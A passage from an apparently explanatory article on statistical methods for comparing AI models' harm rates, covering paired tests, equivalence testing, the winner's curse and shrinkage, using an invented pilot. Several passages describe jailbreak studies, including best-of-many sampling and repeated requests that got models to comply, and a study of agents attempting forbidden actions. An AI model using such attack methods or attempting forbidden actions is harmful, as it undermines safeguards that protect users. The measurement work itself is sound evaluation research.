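Their analysis also suggests that testers can compare two models using fewer items. Removing items on which both models are sure to agree loses no information about which is better, so testers can concentrate on items whose result is likely to differ between the two. However, the harm rate on the remaining items would be misleading, because they are no longer a representative sample.

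When harms are rare, even a large test may have few discordant prompts. In Kaur's comparison of a 1% harm rate with a 0.5% one, the best case is that the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails, so one prompt in 200 would be discordant. A one-sided exact test needs five such prompts, all against the same model, and getting that many with 80% probability would take about 1,350 prompts. This is far fewer than 3,679 but still more than AdvBench or HarmBench contains.

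Speculative decoding speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft text for it to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested whether a looser checking rule made three pairs of models less safe, and McNemar's test gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. Two discordant items in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5, whether the evaluation has 50 items or 5,000. Results like these show only that the models rarely differed in a way the test could count, not that the rule is harmless.

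### Repeated answers and related prompts

Testers can also reduce noise by sampling several answers to each prompt. Miller's planning formula separates the noise that this removes from the noise that it can't:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

The z terms are the usual 1.96 and 0.84. For each model, σ² is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the σ² terms, while adding questions reduces the effect of all three variance terms.

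In one of Miller's examples, where ω² is 1/9 and there is no noise between repeated answers, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but that correlation would give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. Either way, a pilot with 50 or 100 questions is far too small.

Another example has 198 questions, with σ² equal to 1/6 for each model and ω² again 1/9. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even unlimited answers would only lower it to about 6.6 points. About 620 questions answered once would detect the same effect as 198 answered ten times, with less than a third of the answers. Repetition may still be more practical if good questions are hard to write.

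Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise between repeated answers across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped this much because the noise between repeated answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. All of these tests measured correctness, and Wang notes that other kinds of evaluation may behave differently. Repetition will add little to a safety test if the model answers each prompt harmfully either almost always or almost never.

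Some testers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero to avoid variation between answers. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured and can turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between questions, which averaging can't remove. In one worked case, this triples the smallest variance that testers can reach.

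When questions come in related groups, Miller recommends a further correction, clustered standard errors, which allow results within a group to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction made the standard error about three times as large. For a paired comparison, the analyst takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question and subtracts the average difference across all questions. The analyst then adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions.

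This correction matters for the invented pilot, where each prompt appears in four languages. Across all four, A gave 10 harmful answers out of 200 and D gave 29. Treated as independent samples, these counts give a p-value of about 0.001. But suppose each model's failures fall on as few prompts as the table allows, four for A and ten for D. If none of A's four are among D's ten, the clustered paired test gives p ≈ 0.09. If all four are prompts that D fails in every language, it gives p ≈ 0.003. The company can't tell from the table of totals which case is closer to the truth, so it should check the results prompt by prompt before concluding that A is safer.

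### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

In the invented pilot, model A gave 2 harmful answers to the 50 English prompts and model B gave 3. An unpaired exact test gives p = 1, but this doesn't show that the models are equally safe. With only 50 prompts, the test had little chance of detecting a difference, and the approximate 90% confidence interval runs from B being 5 percentage points better to B being 9 points worse.

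In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether blocking an AI agent's forbidden actions makes it attempt fewer of them. With about 252 runs per group, they found no significant effect in any of six models. Their minimum detectable effect was 10 to 13 points, and they acknowledge they can't rule out a smaller deterrent. But they write less carefully in their introduction that models attempt forbidden actions at the same rate with or without the blocking. They also ran each configuration three times, which makes the test weaker than its size suggests. If those three runs always gave the same result, the study would have only 84 independent runs per group and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points.

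To show that two models are about equally safe, testers need an equivalence test, which reverses the usual starting assumption that the models don't differ. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and check whether the data can reject this in both directions. The standard procedure is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, it amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

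Safety decisions more often call for a non-inferiority test, which checks only one direction. A company replacing an old model wants to know that the new one isn't worse by more than the margin, and wouldn't mind if it were much safer. If the two models are in fact equally safe, the number of items needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × variance/margin².

Suppose both models have a 5% harm rate and the margin is two points. For 80% power, the test needs about 1,470 items per model if the samples are independent, or about 620 if both models answer the same items and differ on 4% of them. With 50 independent items per model, the smallest margin the test could support at that power is about 11 points. Few companies would replace a model that has a 5% harm rate with one whose rate might be 16%.

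*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula to plan equivalence tests for compressed models. Two compressed versions of one model gave different results on 17.7% of 1,000 mathematics problems, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving their scores within 0.58 points of each other. At that rate of disagreement, the formula requires 2,730 problems to support a two-point margin.

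Even that number is too low for a two-sided equivalence test. The formula gives each one-sided test 80% power, but both must succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time when the models are equally good. Raising overall power to 80% would take about 3,780 problems. Singh points out that the requirement also grows if the models differ slightly. If a new model's true score is one point lower and the margin is two points, the true difference is only one point from the margin, and the test needs about four times as many items.

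The exact calculation matters when two models never disagree, because the usual approximate interval then has zero width and fits inside any margin, even after ten items. The rule of three is safer. If the models never disagree on n items, they probably differ on fewer than about 3/n of all such items, so supporting a three-point margin takes about 100 items. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* used a three-point margin to supplement its uninformative McNemar tests, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two involved general knowledge and reasoning, not safety.

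### Choosing the margin

A margin chosen after the results are in can be made wide enough to fit them. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, but describes them only as bounds on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. In one replication with a sample of 33, the estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations but the bound was 0.43, and the study advises treating such a result as inconclusive.

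Small estimates can be just as misleading when there is no formal test. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their instructions, treats effects below 0.02 on its scale as unimportant. On one task, 9 of 24 estimates fell below that threshold, but 13 of the 24 came from samples too small to reliably detect an effect of the estimated size. The small estimates are therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

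Before collecting the data, Gringras decided that a difference within a margin of two points would be too small to matter. The study analysed 60,112 responses from six models. One scaffold, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant, so the scaffold probably does make a difference, but it was within the two-point margin.

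That conclusion applies to an average over models and tests, but a company will usually deploy one model. Under another scaffold, which splits each task into parts, the score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4 on the same questions. An average of those two models would have shown a change of one point. A company that wants to use an equivalence result should therefore check that its own model, in the setup it plans to deploy, was tested on enough items to pass the equivalence test on its own.

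## Why the most striking pilot result is usually exaggerated

Model D's 10 harmful answers out of 50 in Swahili were the highest count in the invented pilot. That count probably reflects bad luck as well as real harmfulness, so it would probably be lower with new prompts. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It affects any result chosen for being extreme, so the model that looks safest is also probably less safe than its score suggests.

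### Picking the highest or lowest rate

Suppose all 16 cells of the invented pilot had the same true harm rate, 9.6%. With 50 items per cell, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. If the measured rates are independent and roughly normal, the highest of K rates will on average be κ standard errors above the true rate, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. All K draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the maximum, and its mean is

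κ = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K − 1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. κ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The worst of the 16 cells should therefore come out near 9.6 + 1.77 × 4.2, or about 17%, even though no cell is worse than any other. The exact binomial calculation gives 17.5%.

D's 20% in Swahili is not far above that. If its true rate were 9.6%, a single cell named in advance would have only a 1.9% chance of producing 10 or more harmful answers. The chance that at least one of 16 such cells does so is 1 − (1 − 0.019)^16, or about 27%.

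The same calculation applies to the lowest rate. With four equally safe models and 200 independent items each, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the model that looks safest will on average look about 2 points safer than it is. This can be more dangerous than exaggerating the highest rate, which may only delay a deployment unnecessarily. Suppose a company's ceiling is 8% and all four models have a true rate of 9.6%. A given model would pass about a quarter of the time, but the one with the lowest measured rate would pass about 70% of the time.

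These figures assume independent results, but the cells in the invented pilot share prompts. A hard set of prompts raises every cell's rate together, without widening the gaps between them. If any two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ, the exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With the 0.171 that Keough measured, the worst cell's expected rate falls from 17.0% to 16.3%. Translations can instead increase the exaggeration when models are compared by their totals. If each model always failed on all four versions of a prompt or on none, and different models failed on unrelated prompts, the safest-looking model's advantage from luck would double to about 4 points.

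The true rates are also unlikely to be equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their earlier paper on the "optimizer's curse", confirmed that the exaggeration shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then decides the winner less often. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If real differences made up half of the variance among the 16 cells, the worst cell's rate would be about 5.2 points too high on average, compared with 7.4 if all the cells were equal.

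### Keeping only significant results

Focusing only on statistically significant differences can also exaggerate a result. In a small test, an observed difference has to be large to reach significance, so the differences that reach it are usually larger than the true ones.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed measuring two kinds of error in significant results. An error of sign (Type S) means that the estimate points in the wrong direction, so the safer model looks more harmful. An error of size (Type M) means that it overstates the difference. To calculate how common these errors are, an analyst assumes a true difference D and imagines repeating the study many times. If the estimates are normally distributed around D with standard error s, the share of significant results with the wrong sign is

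Φ(−1.96 − D/s)/power.

The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by D.

If two models have true harm rates of 5% and 10% and each answers 50 independent items, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points. The estimated difference must then be at least 10.3 points, twice the true gap, to be significant. About 16% of estimates are that large, and they average 13 points, or 2.6 times the true gap. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

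| True harm rates | Items per model | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 50 | 6% | 26% | 11 |
| 5% and 10% | 50 | 16% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 5% and 10% | 200 | 48% | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 80% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 5% and 20% | 50 | 64% | under 0.1% | 1.2 |

The normal approximation is rough for 50 items, but the pattern is clear. When one model is twice as harmful as the other, a significant result from a small pilot will usually identify the more harmful model but greatly exaggerate the gap. When the models are almost equally safe, a significant result is unreliable even for telling which one is more harmful.

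The assumed difference has to come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, significant results from a study of that size would exaggerate it 25-fold on average, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign. An analyst who assumed that the true difference was the observed 8 points would have missed this problem. For a safety pilot, larger tests of similar models are a better source for the assumed difference than the pilot's own result.

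Toffalini and Altoè (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these calculations are less useful than many people think. To avoid sign errors, they would test whether a difference exceeds the smallest one that matters, not just whether it differs from zero. To warn of exaggeration, they prefer a bias-corrected estimate or the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the 5% and 10% example, the critical effect size is 10.3 points. Testers can report it without guessing the true difference, so it is more practical for most pilots. The exaggeration ratio is still useful when they have good outside evidence about the likely difference.

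The same problem arises when a team keeps only the changes that seem to help. Suppose a new output filter actually raises the harm rate by 2 points, and the team measures its effect with a standard error of 2 points. The filter will look helpful about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the measurement is off by an average of about 1.53 standard errors, or about 3 points. When the team accepts the filter, it will therefore appear, on average, to lower the harm rate by about 1 point. Small clinical pilots can exaggerate the benefits of treatments for the same reason.

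### How much public leaderboards exaggerate

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks with public results for many models. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software-engineering tasks. The paper's snapshot of it covered 173 models, counting each combination of a language model and agent software as one model.

Their correction simulates the luck in choosing a winner. They start with a table that has one row per task and one column per model. They draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, with replacement, and keep each row intact so that all the models face the same tasks. They then rank the models on this smaller sample and subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. They repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences. Because a smaller sample is noisier, they multiply the average by √(268/500),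 or about 0.73, and subtract the result from the leader's published score. They do the same for every other position on the leaderboard.

The method draws fewer rows than the full table contains because the small gaps between the leading models are partly luck. If the researchers drew a full 500 rows each time, those gaps would still influence which model won. A smaller sample is noisier, so the gaps matter less. In a simulation with known true scores, the method removed about 85% of the winner's bias, while the standard version with full-sized draws removed about 68%.

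On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop was larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The researchers also used the resampled rankings to group models whose order the test couldn't determine, and the top group contained 13 models. Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

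To check the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It was less dependable on the two 50-task benchmarks, where each half had only 25 tasks. On one, the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high, and on the other it was 1.6 points too low. In the simulation, the correction cut the average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points but the root-mean-square error only from 1.97 to 1.55, because much of the random error remained.

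None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety. They test capabilities such as coding, customer service and following instructions, or the general quality of a model's responses. The best result would be exaggerated in safety tests too, because the exaggeration depends on how noisy the results are, how many models are compared and how close their true scores are. But the sizes of the adjustments don't carry over to safety tests. If four models each solve half of all tasks, the best score on a 50-item test would typically be about 57%, which overstates that model's ability by about a seventh. If four models each have a 5% harm rate, the lowest measured rate on a test of the same size would typically be about 2%, which makes that model look less than half as harmful as it is.

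The correction also doesn't account for how much the results would change if the models answered again or a different judge graded the answers, and both can matter in a safety test.

### Allowing for the number of comparisons

Testers can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 16 cells of the invented pilot, that gives 0.31%. At the average harm rate, a result at least as high as D's in Swahili has a probability of 1.9%, about six times that threshold. To meet the threshold, D would have had to give at least 12 harmful answers out of 50.

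Holm published a less demanding method than Bonferroni's in 1979. Testers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, m. If it is at or below that threshold, they compare the next with 5%/(m − 1), then the next with 5%/(m − 2), and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however the results are correlated, and Holm's detects at least as many real differences.

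The four models in the invented pilot form six pairs. If each model's 200 answers were independent, a standard test would give p = 0.001 for A against D, 0.04 for A against C, 0.06 for B against D, and larger values for the other three pairs. The p-value for A against D is below Holm's first threshold of 0.0083. The p-value for A against C would be significant on its own, but it is above the next threshold of 0.01, so the procedure stops there and only A and D differ significantly. Whether even that difference is significant depends on which prompts the two models failed. Accounting for the repeated prompts gives p-values of about 0.003 and 0.09 in the two cases worked out earlier, and only 0.003 is below the first threshold.

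The number of comparisons to count depends on what the company planned. If it already used D and ran the pilot only to decide whether to switch to A, it should count one. If it noticed the gap between A and D after looking at the whole table, it should count all six.

The confidence interval for the highest result needs a similar adjustment. The ordinary exact interval for D in Swahili runs from 10.0% to 33.7%, which just excludes the pilot's average of 9.6%. Widening all 16 intervals so that they are all correct at once in at least 95% of pilots gives 6.7% to 40.8% for this cell. The wider interval is valid even though someone picked the cell after seeing the results, because the 95% guarantee covers all 16 cells together.

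This adjustment can be too cautious when most of the other cells have no realistic chance of being the worst. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents an alternative. For each possible true value of the winner, the method identifies which other cells could plausibly compete with it and assigns almost all of the allowed 5% error to them. The resulting interval is nearly as wide as the fully adjusted one when many cells are close, and shrinks to the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. It also tends to extend further below the winner's measured value than above it, since luck has probably pushed that value up.

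The method handles any pattern of correlation between candidates, which is useful when cells share prompts. It probably wouldn't help much with the invented pilot, though, because D in Swahili has close competition from C in Swahili, with 9 harmful answers, and D in Hindi, with 8. Another approach, shrinkage, pulls noisy estimates toward a group average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found that it reduced the average error by about a fifth across 167 experiments that had replications.

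### Choices made after seeing the results

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if testers know how many comparisons they made. Suppose a team compares two models in each of four languages, with two different judges, and with and without borderline prompts. That gives 16 ways to look for a difference. If the two models were equally safe and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 56%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A reader who sees only the significant result cannot correct for the other 15.

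Each choice can seem reasonable on its own. A tester might drop a prompt because its translation is awkward, or switch to a stricter judge because the first one missed something. These choices become a problem when the results influence them, since a tester is more likely to look for flaws in the prompts or the judge when the result is surprising.

The choice of judge can create a gap between two systems that are equally harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that both truly produce harmful answers half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it misses more harmful answers from one and raises more false alarms about the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60% on average. More prompts wouldn't remove this gap. A team that tries several judges and keeps the one with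 the most striking result could easily end up with a difference of this kind.

Testers should therefore choose the judge, the subsets and the rules for excluding prompts before they see any results. This may be impossible in a pilot, which is run partly to find out whether the prompts and the judge work. Testers can still report every version they tried and treat an unexpected pattern as something to test again.

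### Testing the apparent winner again

The simplest remedy is to collect new data on the result that stood out. For D in Swahili, the company could write 50 new prompts and count the harmful answers. At least 9 would be harmful only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 9.6%, but about 69% of the time if it were 20%. The company doesn't need to correct for the other 15 cells because it chose this one before collecting the new data. Fifty prompts are too few to measure the rate precisely, but testing them takes little work and can show whether the high rate in the pilot was probably real.

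The prompts have to be new, because if the original 50 happened to be unusually hard for D, they would be just as hard the second time. The company should also report the new rate on its own, since averaging it with the original 20% would bring back part of the exaggeration.

A company faces the same problem when it uses test prompts to improve its system. It might try ten versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and keep the one with the fewest harmful answers out of 50. If all ten versions had a true harm rate of 9.6% and their results were independent, the lowest observed rate would average just under 4%. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that reporting the winner's score can make a system look too good and change the conclusion about whether tuning helped. They instead fix the shortlist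 of versions and then repeatedly split a separate pool of test items in two. They use one part to decide how much weight each version gets and the other to measure performance, then average the results over the splits.

New data remove the winner's curse when testers directly measure how often each of a few systems fails, but may not help when a statistical model fills in results that nobody observed. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could improve employment. Methods that relied on a model's predictions still showed gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because the prediction model can be biased even on data it has never seen. A company that used a model to predict harm rates in untested languages,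 and then chose the languages with the lowest predictions, could have the same problem and would need to test those languages directly.

### When finding the worst case is the aim

Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, could reasonably object that their job is to find extremes. This is a good defence when they only want to show that something can happen, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One reproducible example is enough for that, however many attempts it took to find.

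The defence also works when the test is meant to measure the worst case. An attacker who can try 100 times cares about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so a test that counts the best of 100 attempts measures the right thing. But every model or method in the comparison has to get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One had a success rate of 89%, but it had sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most successful. The other had a success rate of 31% with only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

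Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain requests, with the model's randomness set high, the attack succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The defence fails when someone turns the worst finding into a rate. The claim "D is harmful in 20% of its Swahili answers" is just as exaggerated when the testers were looking for the worst result. Even if the company only wants to know how bad the worst language is, the highest measured rate will on average be higher than the highest true rate.

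A longer search is also more likely to turn up a mistake by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a search through 392 harmless answers has a 98% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Someone therefore has to read the worst answer and confirm that it is harmful before it can count as an existence proof.

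## Shrinkage and hierarchical models

D's 20% rate in Swahili is probably too high, because it was the highest of 16 noisy rates in the invented pilot. New prompts would give a better estimate, but a company that has to decide now can improve on the raw figure by using the other 15 rates. Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate toward a group average or a statistical model's prediction, and moves it further when the estimate is based on less data. The method is well established, but the adjusted estimate depends heavily on which results the analyst treats as similar.

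### Why moving toward the average reduces error

Suppose the cells' true rates vary around a common mean with variance τ², and sampling error adds variance σ² to each measured rate. The measured rates then have variance τ² + σ², so they are more spread out than the true ones. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each cell's distance from the mean by a weight w between 0 and 1. Sampling error then contributes w²σ² to the average squared error, and pulling the cells away from their own data contributes (1 − w)²τ². The total is smallest when

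w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the true rates hardly differ, w is near 0 and every cell gets almost the same estimate, which is called complete pooling. If the true rates differ by much more than the noise, w is near 1 and each cell's estimate is close to its own observed rate. Values of w in between give partial pooling.

This argument assumes that the true rates vary around a common mean. In 1961, James and Stein proved that shrinkage reduces total error even without that assumption. Take N independent measurements z with mean z̄ and normal errors of the same known variance, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from z̄. The version of their estimator that shrinks toward the mean is

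z̄ + [1 − (N − 3)σ²/S](z − z̄).

With four or more quantities, shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains this result as a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data.

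A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, illustrates the gain from shrinkage with 18 baseball players. Each had batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, which is about the number of prompts per cell in the invented pilot. The chapter uses these early averages to predict how the players hit over the rest of the season, about 370 more attempts each. The total squared error of the shrunken predictions was 28% of that of the raw averages.

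### Shrinking the invented pilot

The average rate across the invented pilot is 9.6%, and the variance between the 16 cell rates is 0.00247. With 50 items per cell, sampling alone would produce a variance of 0.096 × 0.904/50, or about 0.0017. Subtracting this leaves about 0.0007 for τ², so the true rates appear to have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The weight is 0.0007/0.00247, or about 0.29.

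Model D's Swahili rate of 20% is 10.4 points above the average. Keeping 29% of that distance lowers the estimate to 12.7%. The same calculation raises the estimate for Model A in French from 2% to 7.4%. If the assumptions hold, the typical error in a cell falls from 4.2 points to about 2.3.

Every cell has 50 items, so all the cells get the same weight and their order doesn't change. D in Swahili is still the worst. The order can change when some cells have more data than others. If D's 20% had come from 500 items, it would have fallen only to about 18%.

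The weight is a rough estimate. A 95% interval for the variance between cells allows weights from 0 to about 0.7, which would put D's shrunken Swahili rate between 9.6% and 17%. The James–Stein formula gives a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.29, and a rate of 13.7%. Adjusting for the prompts that the cells share, using the correlation of 0.171 that Keough measured, gives a weight of 0.41 and a rate of 13.9%. Sharing prompts gives the cells some sampling error in common, so less of the spread between them comes from sampling.

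Shrinkage can also replace a separate correction for the winner's curse. Mudd and colleagues prove that a Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment if the analyst views the true effects and the data as drawn together and has a suitable prior (a distribution describing what is plausible before the data arrive). This applies to a company that tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those it launches. A company that keeps retesting the same change and uses only the tests that the change passed would still need an adjustment.

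### Choosing what to shrink toward

The calculation treats all 16 cells as alike, even though D has the highest or joint-highest rate in every language and Swahili has the highest rate for every model. A simple alternative gives each model and each language its own effect. The overall rates for D and for Swahili are both 14.5%, which is 4.9 points above the 9.6% average. Adding both differences to the average predicts a rate of about 19.4% for D in Swahili.

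Shrinking toward that prediction barely moves the measured 20%, however small the weight. The weight here is zero, because the cells differ from their predicted rates by less than sampling error alone would normally produce. Other cells move more. C's rate in Hindi, for example, rises from 6% to 9.9%. If the company's limit were 15%, the first calculation would put D in Swahili below it and the second well above it, although both use the same 800 answers.

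The 19.4% is probably also too high, because it treats the averages for D and Swahili as exact. Each average comes from only 200 answers, and each was the highest of four. The same formula gives a weight of 0.72 for the four model averages and 0.61 for the four language averages. These weights shrink D's effect from 4.9 points to 3.5 and Swahili's to 3.0, which lowers the prediction to about 16%.

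The 16% estimate seems the most reasonable of the three. The flat average leaves out relevant evidence, since D also gave 19 harmful answers to the 150 prompts in other languages. The analyst still has to judge whether a model's behaviour in one language is a good guide to its behaviour in another, because there are too few cells to settle that with a formula.

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used real language-model results to test shrinkage toward predictions. They estimated four models' accuracy on each topic from small samples of large question sets, each covering at least 40 topics or tasks. Their method combined the raw average with a prediction based on features such as the topic's description, the model's identity and its confidence in its answers. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and treated accuracy on the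 full datasets as the truth.

On multiple-choice tests, the combination had about 30% less squared error than the raw averages and about 20% less than the predictions alone. Removing the model's identity or its confidence scores from the prediction increased the error most, while removing the topic descriptions had little effect. On a text-generation test made up of BIG-bench tasks, the predictions were poor, and shrinkage increased the squared error from 0.0010 for the raw averages to 0.0016. These tests mostly measured accuracy, so the gain for harm rates could be larger or smaller.

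### A model for prompts, models and languages

A hierarchical model estimates all these effects together. For harmful and harmless answers, a natural choice is a logistic model, which works with the log-odds of a harmful answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that predicted rates always stay between 0 and 1:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + item + model + language + model-by-language.

Here μ sets the average level. The item effect allows some prompts to draw harmful answers from every model, and the model and language effects likewise allow harmful answers to be more common for some models and in some languages. The model-by-language effect represents a weakness of one model in one language beyond what the other effects predict. Each kind of effect has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, which the analyst estimates from the data. When that standard deviation is small, the estimated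 effects shrink strongly toward zero.

The choice of scale also affects the prediction. Adding the effects of D and Swahili in log-odds, without shrinking them, gives about 21% instead of 19.4%. Fitting the full model requires the answers to each prompt, which the table of totals doesn't include. Analysts usually fit it by Bayesian methods, which combine a prior with the data to give a posterior distribution for every effect. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of that distribution.

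In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. They demonstrate it on three sets of results:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both.
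- A comparison of the same model with GPT-4o, on four tests of 257 to 3,498 questions, found much the same differences as conventional significance tests. With that much data, shrinkage had little effect.
- Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for agents, giving 11,650 results. Most tasks were ones that the models either always or never solved. A version that gave each task its own success rate fitted this pattern better than one that didn't. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but didn't help o1 on the hardest tasks.

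Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but none of these demonstrations compares its estimates with known true values at that size. The demonstrations also measure capabilities rather than harm. The case for using hierarchical models in small safety pilots therefore relies more on general statistical theory and on tests like those by Fogliato and colleagues.

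The analyst can also add an effect for the judge. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed using Bayesian models to evaluate an AI model and check its automated judge for bias at the same time.

The clustering method of Llewellyn and colleagues pools similar prompts instead of languages, then averages the groups with equal weight. Because nobody knows the right number of groups, the method averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results. Llewellyn and colleagues tested it on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, running each of four sets of attacks 25 times. On held-out prompts, it reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%.

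One set of attacks tried to make the models output terminal control codes. Raw averages gave success rates of 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Clustering changed the rates to 26% and 24%. With groups assigned by people, they were 20% and 23%, so Pythia looked slightly more vulnerable. Weighting groups equally also changes what is measured, from how often these prompts succeed to how often a typical kind of attack does. Because the ranking of the two models reverses when the groups change, it is weak grounds for choosing between them.

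*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) used a hierarchical model to study why accuracy differs between languages. It tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Languages typically differed by about 8 points of accuracy on understanding tasks and 9 on reasoning tasks. Features such as a language's script, family and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks (90% interval 57–93%) and 92% on reasoning tasks (73–99%).

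They then divided the variation that remained after accounting for the benchmarks and these features, as well as two measures of how each model handles each language:

| Source of remaining variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark-by-model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model-by-language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark-by-language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Differences in how text-splitting affects each model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
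| Language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The small shares for language understate how much language matters, because its measured features had already explained most of its effect. The model-by-language shares correspond to typical differences of 4 to 5 points. If harm rates varied by a similar amount, these differences would be at least as large as the sampling error in a 50-item cell, and shrinking every cell all the way to a prediction based only on its model and language would be a mistake. However, *DEPART* measures accuracy, so separate work on multilingual safety tests has to establish whether harm rates behave this way.

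### Hiding a dangerous cell

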